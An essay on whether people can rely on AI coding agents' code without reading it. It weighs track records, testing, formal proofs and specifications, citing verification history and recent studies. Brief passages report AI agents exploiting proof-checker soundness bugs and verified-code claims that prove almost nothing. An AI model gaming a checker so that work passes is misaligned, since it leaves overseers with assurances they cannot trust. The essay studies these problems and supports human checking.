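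An agent is therefore more like a colleague than a compiler or a library. A colleague also takes requests in English, never writes quite the same thing twice, and hands over code that nobody has used yet. The argument would be stronger if it were based on how programmers rely on colleagues. They do use each other's code without reading it, though someone else on the team may have reviewed it. Part of the justification is the colleague's record, and here an agent could have the advantage, because a popular one has completed far more tasks than any person could.

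The rest of the justification is that a colleague is answerable. Other people can ask why the code is as it is, and the colleague will probably have to fix it if it breaks and will face consequences for a run of bad work. Hardwig notes that people who cannot assess an expert's reasons may still reasonably refuse to defer if they think the expert is biased, lying or covering for others. Such facts matter less between equals, who can test each other's arguments. The shop's owner cannot read code, so they need this information about character, and it isn't clear what would replace it for an agent. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that opaque AI systems don't fit the accepted account of how scientists come to know things through networks of trust. Relying on the coding agent raises a similar problem, because it takes over some of a colleague's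 work but the evidence for relying on it has to be mostly the kind we have for instruments.

Someone is responsible for an agent's code, usually the person who accepted it. They can take the blame for a fault and promise to get it fixed. But if they never understood the code, they can't explain why it was written that way, and that ability is a large part of what makes a colleague who wrote the code worth relying on.

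The table also leaves out who has to change the code later. Programmers hardly ever edit what a compiler produces. They change their own source code and compile it again, and when a library needs work, its maintainers normally do it. But an agent's code stays in the shop's codebase, and the shop has to maintain it. To use an agent as a true compiler, the team would keep its requests, throw the code away, and generate the whole program again after every change. The requests would have to include everything that matters, including what happens when somebody returns a jumper. Anything they left out could come out differently each time. Teams that keep and edit the code aren't using the agent as a compiler, so the comparison gives them no reason to think they can do without understanding the code.

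### What record would be enough

A defender of agents has a good reply to most of this, which is that defined languages, repeatable output and the rest matter because they are signs of reliability, and we don't need the signs if we can measure reliability directly. A compiler for a language with no written rules would deserve a good deal of trust if it had produced the right result a million times in a row, and so would an agent with a similar record.

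Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, doubt that such measurement is possible for software. Every "if" in a program roughly doubles the number of routes through it. With one "if" per ten lines, a 1,000-line program has about 10³⁰ routes, and testing them all at one per second would take trillions of times the age of the universe. They argue that ordinary statistical sampling can't replace testing every route, because nothing guarantees that software errors follow a pattern that sampling can capture. Their *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* extends the argument to any finite inquirer, however fast.

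This seems too strong as an objection to keeping a record. Suppose the shop draws 500 of last year's orders at random and checks the delivery charge on each. Statisticians can then estimate the share of all last year's charges that were wrong without knowing anything about the routes inside the program. They can estimate the share of an agent's changes that cause trouble in the same way. But the sample can't reveal faults on routes that last year's orders never took. So Symons and Horner are right that a good record doesn't locate the remaining errors, and it becomes a poor guide if the program's use changes.

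A useful record would also have to be long. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of an agent's changes causes a serious fault. If failures are independent, the owner needs a record of about 3,000 changes, even if none has failed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one change a day, the shop would need more than eight years. Meta's RACER agent lands about 3,000 changes in a week. But if an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, failures are not independent, and 3,000 changes may be too few.

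The changes would need to resemble the ones in question. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one, and OpenAI's agents did far better on some kinds of task than on others. The two philosophers also point out that a simulation model eventually stabilizes after a period of constant tinkering. But a small shop may never use the same version of an agent for even one year, let alone eight.

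Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, and that shouldn't depend only on the agent's own tests. The refund problem would appear weeks later, when a customer sent something back, so the record has to follow each change for months. It also has to include risky changes, since a good record on low-risk ones, like that of Meta's RADAR system, is little help to someone about to let an agent rewrite a payment system. An average can also hide the most serious failures, and one change that exposes customers' card details is worse than a thousand harmless mistakes in the wording of emails.

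A large company could probably assemble a record like this for narrow, repetitive chores, which would make a strong argument for using the code unread. The small shop has to rely on the records of other people, whose requests and codebases are different, so it has much less reason for confidence. Even an excellent record would be evidence only that the next change will probably do what the owner asked. It wouldn't help anyone predict what happens to refunds if the threshold rises to £70.

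### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians had a version of this dispute long before coding agents. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it by reading through it. Nobody could do that with this proof, so Tymoczko thought belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Critics replied that much of traditional mathematics rests on the same kind of evidence. Their reply is very close to the argument from compilers and libraries.

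According to experimentalmath.info, some people complained that the proof of the four-color theorem amounted to "the computer says". Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the procedure, which Appel and Haken corrected in a 1989 manuscript, and another team published a new computer-based proof in 1996. By then there was much better reason to believe the theorem. Yet Robin Thomas, a member of that team, still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that mathematicians did not fully understand the result.

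The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI-generated papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worried about a surge in submissions and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665.

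STOC now requires each submission to include a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that all listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission. Reviewers may use language models to help check that a result is correct, but the committee still wants a person who can explain the work.

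A software team could adopt a similar rule and ask whoever accepts an agent's change to explain it to a colleague. The team would have more reason to do this than the conference, because working code may still have to change when the refund policy does, while a correct theorem stays correct. But a recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding, since a speaker can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. A colleague's questions would be harder to rehearse for, such as what happens when a customer with a £60 order sends back the jumper.

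## What tests and proofs establish about a program

A test or a proof is evidence about the code the agent has just handed over, unlike a track record, which is evidence about the agent. The shop's delivery function contains one `if`, so it has only two paths, and the agent's £60 and £20 tests cover both. The function still gives the wrong answer for an order of exactly £50, which takes the same path as the £60 order.

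### The arithmetic of testing

In larger programs, even covering every path soon becomes impractical. A program with 40 independent two-way branches has 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer running a million tests a second would need roughly 13 days to try each path once. With 60 branches, it would need about 36,500 years. In real programs, branches are seldom fully independent, which removes some paths, but loops add many more.

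In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) consider the usual ways around this problem. Programmers can try to run each function at least once, but a function with ten branches has about 1,000 paths, and a single run takes only one. They can run many tests in parallel, but each step of a large climate simulation depends on the steps before it, so they can't split the simulation into pieces and test them separately. They can also leave the program running under normal conditions and count the failures. Symons and Horner think this "soak testing" is worth doing, but deny that its results in general apply to paths the program hasn't taken.

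Soak testing can put an upper limit on a program's failure rate if the tests are a random sample of real use. The calculation is the same as for an agent's record of changes. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3/n, that chance is about 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When p is larger, the chance is smaller. This gives the *rule of three*: after n random tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 passes, that limit is 0.1%.

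A computer can run 3,000 tests of delivery charges in moments, but somebody has to know the right charge for each test order, and calculating it with the same code would be circular.

A program can also satisfy the bound and still contain a fault. Suppose one order in 2,000 comes to exactly £50, so the true failure rate is 0.05%. A random draw of 3,000 orders will include no such order about 22% of the time, and every test will then pass. The bound will be correct, but the fault will remain. The bound also applies only while customers buy the same mix of things as when the orders were sampled. If the shop introduces a £25 gift box and many customers buy two, the failure rate will jump even though the code hasn't changed. If the code does change, the bound no longer applies. And if an agent keeps editing until a fixed set of tests passes, it has fitted the code to those tests, so they no longer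 count as a random draw.

*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) compares testing software with test-driving a car. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict how the car will manage on a steep hill or in bad weather. But a car that resembled software might drive beautifully and then explode because exactly 26 leaves had blown under it.

### Splitting a bill, with proof

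A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The usual way to state what it proves is a *Hoare triple*, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published the method in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, C is a piece of code, and P and Q are logical statements. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. For example, {x ≥ 0} `x = x + 1` {x ≥ 1} is a correct triple. Replacing x in the postcondition with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 1, which is equivalent to the precondition, x ≥ 0. This check covers every possible x without running the code.

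A triple applies only to runs in which C finishes, so code that runs forever satisfies every triple. A full proof of correctness must also show that the code stops.

Suppose a function splits a total, in cents, among n people. Each person gets the total divided by n, rounded down, which Python writes as `total // n`. If r cents remain, the first r people get one extra cent each.

```
def split(total, n):
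    base = total // n
    r = total % n          # the remainder
    shares = []
    for i in range(n):     # i runs from 0 to n - 1
        if i < r:
            shares.append(base + 1)
        else:
            shares.append(base)
    return shares
```

The precondition is that both inputs are whole numbers and n is at least 1. The postcondition is that the shares add up to the total. To prove something about a loop, one looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that after k passes, the shares so far add up to k × base plus the smaller of k and r. The proof goes:

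1. Division with rounding down guarantees that total = n × base + r, where r is at least 0 and less than n.
2. Before the first pass, k is 0 and there are no shares. Both sides of the invariant are 0.
3. Suppose the invariant holds after k passes. If k is less than r, the next pass adds base + 1, and the smaller of k and r also goes up by one. Otherwise the next pass adds base, and the smaller of the two stays at r. Either way the invariant holds after k + 1 passes.
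4. The loop stops after n passes. The shares then add up to n × base plus the smaller of n and r, which is r.
5. By step 1, that sum is the total.

So the shares add up to the original amount for every whole number of cents and any number of people. For example, splitting 100 cents three ways gives 34, 33 and 33.

Suppose another part of the program refunds a bill by calling the same function with −100. The function rounds −33⅓ down to −34, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the first two people get −33 and the third gets −34.

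| Person | Paid | Got back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 33 | One cent out of pocket |
| Second | 33 | 33 | Even |
| Third | 33 | 34 | One cent ahead |

The shares add up to 100 in one case and −100 in the other, as proved. The proof is correct, and every test of whether the shares add up would pass.

A reader who understood the program would have asked whether everybody gets back what they paid. They would know that each person's refund should cancel their charge, and may also know that rounding down treats negative numbers differently from positive ones. The question is easy to turn into a requirement that each person's share of −t be minus their share of t. Once somebody writes that down, a tool will show almost immediately that the function violates it, because the function fails whenever the bill does not divide evenly. The function is also easy to fix by having it split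 the positive amount and reverse the signs when the total is negative.

But a customer might get the 100 cents back in two refunds of 50. The repaired function splits each refund into 17, 17 and 16, for totals of 34, 34 and 32, so the second person gets back a cent too much and the third a cent too little. No version of `split` that takes only an amount and a number of people can prevent this in general. It would split one cent the same way every time, so if the money came back in a hundred one-cent refunds, the same person would get all of it. The refund code has to look up what each person paid, which means changing the program's design beyond this function.

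Formal methods could have helped earlier. If the author had required the total to be zero or more, a tool that also checks callers would have rejected the refund code, and somebody would have had to think about refunds. But the proof works without that restriction, so the author had no reason to add it unless they had already thought of refunds. Likewise, anyone can add and prove the requirement about getting one's money back, but only after thinking of it.

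The postcondition omits refunds, and a function that charged the whole bill to the first person would also satisfy it. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes a real case that is nearly as small. Its author collects formally verified versions of leftpad, a function that pads text to a given length, and came across an article arguing that most, if not all, of them have bugs.

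### What no checker can do

Rice's theorem limits automatic checking. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always determine whether a program splits bills so that the shares add up. If one could, it could also determine whether any program X stops on a given input. We could write a new program that runs X on that input, ignores the result, and then calls `split`. The new program splits bills correctly if X stops and never splits anything if X runs for ever, so checking it would show whether X stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input.

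The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one about `split`. It also allows a checker that answers correctly for many programs and gives no answer for the rest. A machine can still check a proof it is given, because it only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. The theorem gives no reason to prefer reading code, because nobody has a method of reading that works on every program either.

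Symons and Horner offer a separate argument, which they say would hold even if Turing's problem had a solution. In logic, a *model* of a set of statements is any structure in which they are all true. Symons and Horner's argument runs:

1. To verify a program completely, one must match every model of its specification with some model of the program.
2. A specification that includes arithmetic has infinitely many models that differ in structure.
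3. Each match is a separate act that takes at least some minimum time.
4. So complete verification would take for ever.

They discuss the objection that many of these models contain strange extra numbers that no programmer means, and reply that a specification need not, in principle, exclude such models. The third premise seems weaker to me than it does to them, or at least much in need of support, because five steps of reasoning about `split` covered infinitely many totals, and a single logical derivation likewise holds in every model of its axioms.

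Symons and Horner say that probably no working scientist in the field is looking for the fully general method they rule out. They also conclude that existing methods are practical only for systems with fewer than about ten branches. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their report that engineers have used model checking, an automatic search through the states a system can reach, to verify circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states.

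### The dispute over program verification

A proof might exist and still fail to convince anyone. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs about programs would always be in this position:

1. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own words, use the result and build on it.
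2. Proofs about real programs are extremely long and very dull, so nobody will do any of this with them.
3. So these proofs cannot earn the trust that theorems earn.

They had good examples for the first premise. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group proved contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both badly wanted to. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof only when a third group's proof supported the Americans.

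The paper was influential. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, thanked the journal for the first article he had enjoyed there since joining its parent society in 1973, and said he now knew why he shouldn't look for proofs of his company's programs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), funding for program verification fell and students were told to stay out of the field.

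The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal, replying that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't settle which. A later comment on Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) grants that the paper made excellent observations, but criticizes it for setting sensible engineers who ignore verification against verification's most naive supporters, with nobody in between.

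The reply that has lasted best came from W. D. Maurer, also in 1979. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, quote his comparison with compilers, which produce machine code that nobody reads but people trust anyway. If a machine can check each step of a proof, it doesn't matter that no human would want to. Asperti and colleagues point out that researchers had by then checked several large proofs this way, including one of the four-colour theorem.

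That is a good answer to the argument as De Millo and colleagues put it, but it gives up the explanation a proof can provide. Asperti and colleagues take from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie the idea that proofs have always served two purposes, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why, and that computers may now separate them. A machine-checked proof about a program serves the first purpose, and a person who has one may know that the shares add up without knowing how the function works. De Millo and colleagues had themselves quoted the mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki on the point that checking a proof step by step is not enough to understand it.

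Three other objections in the 1979 paper don't depend on whether anyone reads proofs. One is that what people want from a program is stated informally and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. Maurer agreed, and said that a proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, neither valid without the other. With `split`, all the trouble was in the informal part.

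De Millo and colleagues also said that checking a program against its specification is useful only if people arrived at the two independently, and that in practice programmers change each in light of the other. This problem seems more serious now than it did in 1979, because one agent can write the code, the specification and the proof, and the same misunderstanding of the owner's request can end up in all three.

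The remaining objection is that requirements change. A sorting algorithm's specification may stay the same for decades, but a billing system's requirements vary from day to day. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a program that differed by a single line. They cited the payroll of the French national railway, with more than 3,000 pay rates, as an extreme case of complexity.

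In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument against verification, that nobody can prove a program will perform correctly when it runs. As Barwise summarizes the argument in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, proofs deal with abstract objects, but a running program is part of a physical machine, and people can learn how a physical machine behaves only by observation, which is uncertain. Fetzer's main target was Hoare, who had written that programmers could in principle discover everything about a program's behaviour by deduction from its text. A reader of Barwise's column pointed out that Hoare's original statement included the words "in any given environment", which make the claim much more modest.

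Fetzer's argument made verification researchers furious. Peter Ladkin, quoted in *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Graydon, 2014), later called it a red herring that rests on an equivocation. Ladkin says a program can be correct only relative to some specification. This is true and important, but Fetzer could accept it and still ask whether the chip will do what the specification requires.

Barwise gave a better diagnosis in 1989. A proof is about a mathematical model of the program and the machine, and people forget that the model is not the machine. Engineers also rely on a model when they calculate the load on a bridge. The theorem is as certain as any in mathematics, but how far it applies to the real machine depends on how well the model fits. Barwise thinks the fit is usually better than average for computers, because people built the machines and know how they work.

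The bill-splitter shows what can happen when a proof's assumptions don't match the language the program runs in. Step 1 of the proof assumes that whole-number division rounds down. It does in Python, but in C and Java it rounds towards zero. If a programmer copied `split` into Java line by line, −100 would split into −33, −33 and −33. The remainder would be −1, so nobody would get an extra cent, and a cent of the refund would disappear. The proof is still valid for the Python function, but it doesn't apply to the Java version.

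Barwise worried more about the model of the program's users and surroundings, which hardly anybody writes down. Proving that a program carries out a certain method doesn't help if the method is wrong for the job. Barwise says many faults in released software come from situations or uses that nobody anticipated. The refund in the bill-splitter was one such use. Barwise also says that modelling a person at a keyboard is much harder than modelling a computer.

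Paulson, who has worked on proof software for decades, revisited Fetzer's argument in March 2025. He pointed out that mathematical models in physics don't guarantee what will happen in the future either, yet people use them to land on the moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that proof makes testing unnecessary. That seems right, though a few people do say something very close to that.

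### Verified systems and their faults

Researchers have verified real programs, contrary to De Millo and colleagues' prediction that an automatic verifier for such programs, if anyone built one, would never print "VERIFIED". CompCert, a compiler for the language C, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the source program does. seL4, an operating system kernel (the central part that controls access to memory and the processor), has a proof that its code meets its specification.

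Verified software has a good record. In a 2011 study, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found faults in the unverified parts of CompCert but none in its verified optimisation stages. This supports Paulson's conclusion that bugs don't turn up in verified code.

Paulson also asked Gerwin Klein, one of the seL4 researchers, what they still test. They test kernel code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that the interface is what people intended. A proof can't confirm this because the logic doesn't include people's intentions, so a person has to look at what the kernel does and decide whether it is what they wanted.

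CompCert and seL4 show that a working system can be verified. They are a weaker answer to the objection about change, because people have debated the meaning of C for decades and written down the results, and a kernel offers a fairly small set of services. A shop's refund policy, by contrast, may exist only in the owner's head until a customer returns something.

AI is reducing the work that proofs require. If an agent can rewrite a proof overnight after every edit to the program, it matters much less that the edit invalidates the old one. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann expects language models to write such proofs without human help, and says that people could then use AI-written code confidently without looking at it.

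In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a new version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This would also be true of two functions that returned their input unchanged, but other proofs cover the compression format.

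kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified and give up early. The agent then set 16 fuzzers on the program for about 19 hours. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program enormous numbers of strange inputs and watches for crashes. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. (The rule of three doesn't apply here, since fuzzers choose inputs that ordinary users would hardly ever send.)

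It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. If a 156-byte file listed its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the listed size against the size of the file before relying on it. Nobody had made that check a requirement for lean-zip, so no proof would fail without it.

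The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum passed that limit and started again from zero. The runtime then reserved only about 23 bytes for far more data. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime worked, as Lean proofs about running programs generally do. The author reported the fault, and a correction was soon under way.

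Both faults were therefore in parts of the program that no one had proved correct. This supports Paulson's view of verified code, but it counts against using such code without inspecting any of it, since users run the whole program, including the archive reader and runtime. Someone has to at least check which parts have been proved. The specialist who wrote the blog post expected any bug in the stripped-down code to be an error in verified code and was wrong about the archive reader, which suggests that even specialists can misjudge what has been proved.

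A proof checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean's compiled code for extracting part of a text sometimes gave a different answer from the operation's logical definition. The company used both answers to derive a contradiction, which makes it possible to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was in the compiled code, not in Lean's *kernel*, which checks each step of a proof. A careful user could have noticed the trick, because Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this one included trust in the compiler.

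A fault found a few weeks earlier gave no such warning. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a flaw in the kernel itself that let it accept a proof that 0 = 1, with no unusual assumptions listed. The flaw was found because somebody had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and a second, independently written checker accepted the disproof.

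Nobody is likely to hit this flaw by accident, since exploiting it took deliberate, ingenious construction. But an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something doesn't look for proofs the way a mathematician does. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that he expected more cases.

Three days after the disproof appeared, another programmer traced it to the flaw and published a short example. De Moura submitted a correction the same day. Lean's users had refused to believe a surprising result and worked out what was wrong. This resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification could never have, but people applied it to the checker everyone uses rather than to the thousands of proofs nobody reads.

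## Checking specifications and explanations instead of code

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification without anybody reading the program or the proof. Somebody still has to judge the specification, and some programmers suggest that people read that and nothing else. Others would have people read assertions, which are conditions written into a program that raise an error if they turn out false, or the agent's own summary of what it wrote. The argument for reading specifications goes:

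1. A machine can check that code meets a specification.
2. The specification is shorter than the code and easier to read.
3. A person who reads it can tell whether it asks for what they want.
4. So a person can get the assurance they need from the specification and leave the code unread.

The case for checking specifications instead of code is partly economic. The verified kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, which Kleppmann calculates as half a person-day per line of code. If AI writes the proofs, people only have to work on the specifications, which takes expertise but far less time than writing proofs. Kleppmann also imagines agents translating specifications into ordinary language and back, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable.

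### Agents that write the proofs

*P³* (2026) defines *verified code generation* as a task in which a language model receives a formal specification and must produce both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Agents have become good at the proofs. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents with no special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software-verification tasks, so scores on these tasks now barely separate the best agents. The benchmark in *SeVerus* (2026) is harder because it removes, level by level, the intermediate results that human experts had prepared for each proof. The strongest agent solved the last level, which provides the least help, for 52 of 60 verification targets, but reliably solved only 35% of the levels.

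The largest demonstration so far used a very short specification. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input under 64 MB could make the tested code crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, not whole libraries, and assume a model of the processor and operating system.

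Checking the specification instead of the code works about as well here as it ever could. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, but the requirement that the code doesn't crash is easy to understand and suits nearly every library.

It also leaves out most of what people want from software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, the online shop doesn't crash when it refunds £15.01 for a £20 jumper.

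### Specifications with gaps

To rule out a bad refund, somebody has to write a specification for refunds. Agents can try to write specifications too, but they are much worse at it than at writing proofs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues, which are reports of problems in existing software. In one issue, a plotting library drew histograms whose axes cut off part of the plot. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point. It also requires the box to touch the outermost point on each side, because otherwise an enormous box would pass.

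They then had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues and ran hidden tests on the results. The ranges below come from three verification tools.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue, with instructions to write a specification and verify code against it | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped partly because it showed the agent which functions to change. Giving the agent only that information raised the figure to 88.2%, so the rest of the specification added about seven percentage points. A specification the agent wrote for itself did not help.

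When AI auditors examined specifications that the model had written, only 56% passed on average. The specifications that failed were usually right about the functions they covered but didn't cover enough of them. An agent could make the same mistake in the shop by specifying the delivery charge perfectly and omitting refunds, and the proof would still succeed. The auditors' verdicts are evidence rather than proof, as Ma and colleagues say. But the auditors failed 92% of the specifications that went with unsuccessful fixes, against about half of those that went with successful ones, without having seen which fixes succeeded.

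The same study also gives a reason to want specifications. Of the fixes that passed every hidden test, an audit found inputs on which nearly a third behaved differently from the correct fix. (Some of these may be harmless, since an issue doesn't always settle what should happen on every input.)

In other systems, the word "verified" has meant very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran an existing system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed such things as that the program would stop, but nothing general about its answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the verifier's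 acceptance rate as if it measured correctness, rather than the system itself, whose prompt included an example without a postcondition.

A postcondition can also be too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. One way to catch this is to turn the postcondition into a runnable check and see whether it rejects wrong answers. Ma and colleagues similarly put small faults, called mutations, into correct code and require that the altered code no longer verifies. Neither check helps with a function that is missing from the specification.

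Some systems, such as the one in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), write the code and the specification together to make the proof easier. But the specification then lacks the independence that De Millo and colleagues thought it needed.

### Can programmers judge an assertion?

If agents leave gaps in specifications, the proposal depends on people noticing them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether they do. Their introductory example is a function called `has_close_elements`, which should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model offers a postcondition equivalent to this one, with `ret` standing for the function's answer:

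```
assert not ret or any(abs(x - y) < threshold
    for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
```

In words, either the answer is False, or some pair of different numbers is closer together than the threshold. This looks reasonable but has two errors.

One is an error of completeness. If the function returns False, the assertion passes without checking anything, so a function that always returned False would satisfy it. For the list 1.0, 1.2 with a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True, but the assertion still passes if the function returns False.

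The other is an error of correctness. The writer wanted to avoid comparing a number with itself, but `x != y` compares values, not positions in the list, so it also skips two separate entries that happen to be equal. With the list 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 and the same threshold, a working function returns True because the two 2.0s are zero apart. The assertion skips that pair, and the remaining pairs are 7 apart, so it raises an error even though the function's answer is correct.

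In their experiment, Kaufman and colleagues gave each of 26 functions from HumanEval a correct and an incorrect postcondition. The incorrect ones would reject some right answer, as in the second error above. Each postcondition was shown either without a comment or with one in ordinary language that was exact, stricter than the assertion (over-specified), looser than it (under-specified), or wrong in both directions. That made 260 combinations, and each of 86 Python programmers judged about ten. They saw the function's code and description, could assume that the code was right, and had to say whether the postcondition was correct and how confident they were.

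Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not they were right. They took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Experience made no detectable difference.

The programmers weren't guessing, even though 49% is close to chance, since they accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones. How much such a review helps depends on how many of the postconditions are correct to begin with. If an agent writes 100, of which 90 are correct, and reviewers judge them as these programmers did, the reviewers will accept about 67 correct ones and 5 incorrect ones. The share of incorrect postconditions falls from 10% of those written to about 7% of those accepted, but the reviewers also reject about 23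 correct ones.

The results varied greatly between functions. For `has_close_elements`, 77% recognised the correct postcondition and 18% the incorrect one. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, the figures were 92% and 10%. But for one that matches parentheses, people were much better at recognising the incorrect postcondition. Each percentage is based on about 14 judgements, so the figures are rough.

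The experiment has other limits. The functions were short, and a single assertion could sum up most of what each one did. The postconditions came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models presumably write fewer incorrect postconditions, though the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot. Kaufman and colleagues also chose functions for which a model had produced a plausible but wrong postcondition. They had designed the study to examine comments, so they did not expect the gap between 74% and 49%, and their analysis of it is exploratory. On the other hand, these programmers could compare the assertion with correct code, which someone who reads the specification instead of the code can't do.

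People seem to have some sense of how much a specification covers. The programmers' ratings of completeness correlated weakly with the number of mutations each correct postcondition could detect.

A careful expert can do far better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers, who knew Lean, compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions without a model's help. An error counted only if the reviewer could produce a test case that exposed it. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the programs correct revealed an error in only one more. We don't know how many errors the reviewer missed, but the result is a good argument for reading specifications, because proving a program correct can't be expected to reveal a mistake it shares with its specification. The review required an expert, a set of questions for each part of a problem, and a test case for every error,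 which is much more than glancing at an assertion before approving a pull request.

Readers' opinions of a specification are much weaker evidence. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing its purpose. Because confidence had little to do with accuracy in the other experiment, these ratings mainly show that the specifications read well.

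### Why an explanation can raise confidence

Kleppmann suggests having an agent translate a specification into ordinary language, which is roughly what the comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment did. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but overall they made no significant difference to accuracy, even when they were exact. People also spent longer on the task when it included a comment.

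The clearest harm came from under-specified comments. For the function that finds common elements, the correct postcondition requires the result to be sorted, to come from both lists and to contain no duplicates. The under-specified comment omits the ban on duplicates. People were significantly less accurate with comments of this kind than with exact ones. They were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment, though Kaufman and colleagues treat this difference as anecdotal. Yet their confidence was slightly but significantly higher than with no comment, at 4.25 against 3.99 out of 5.

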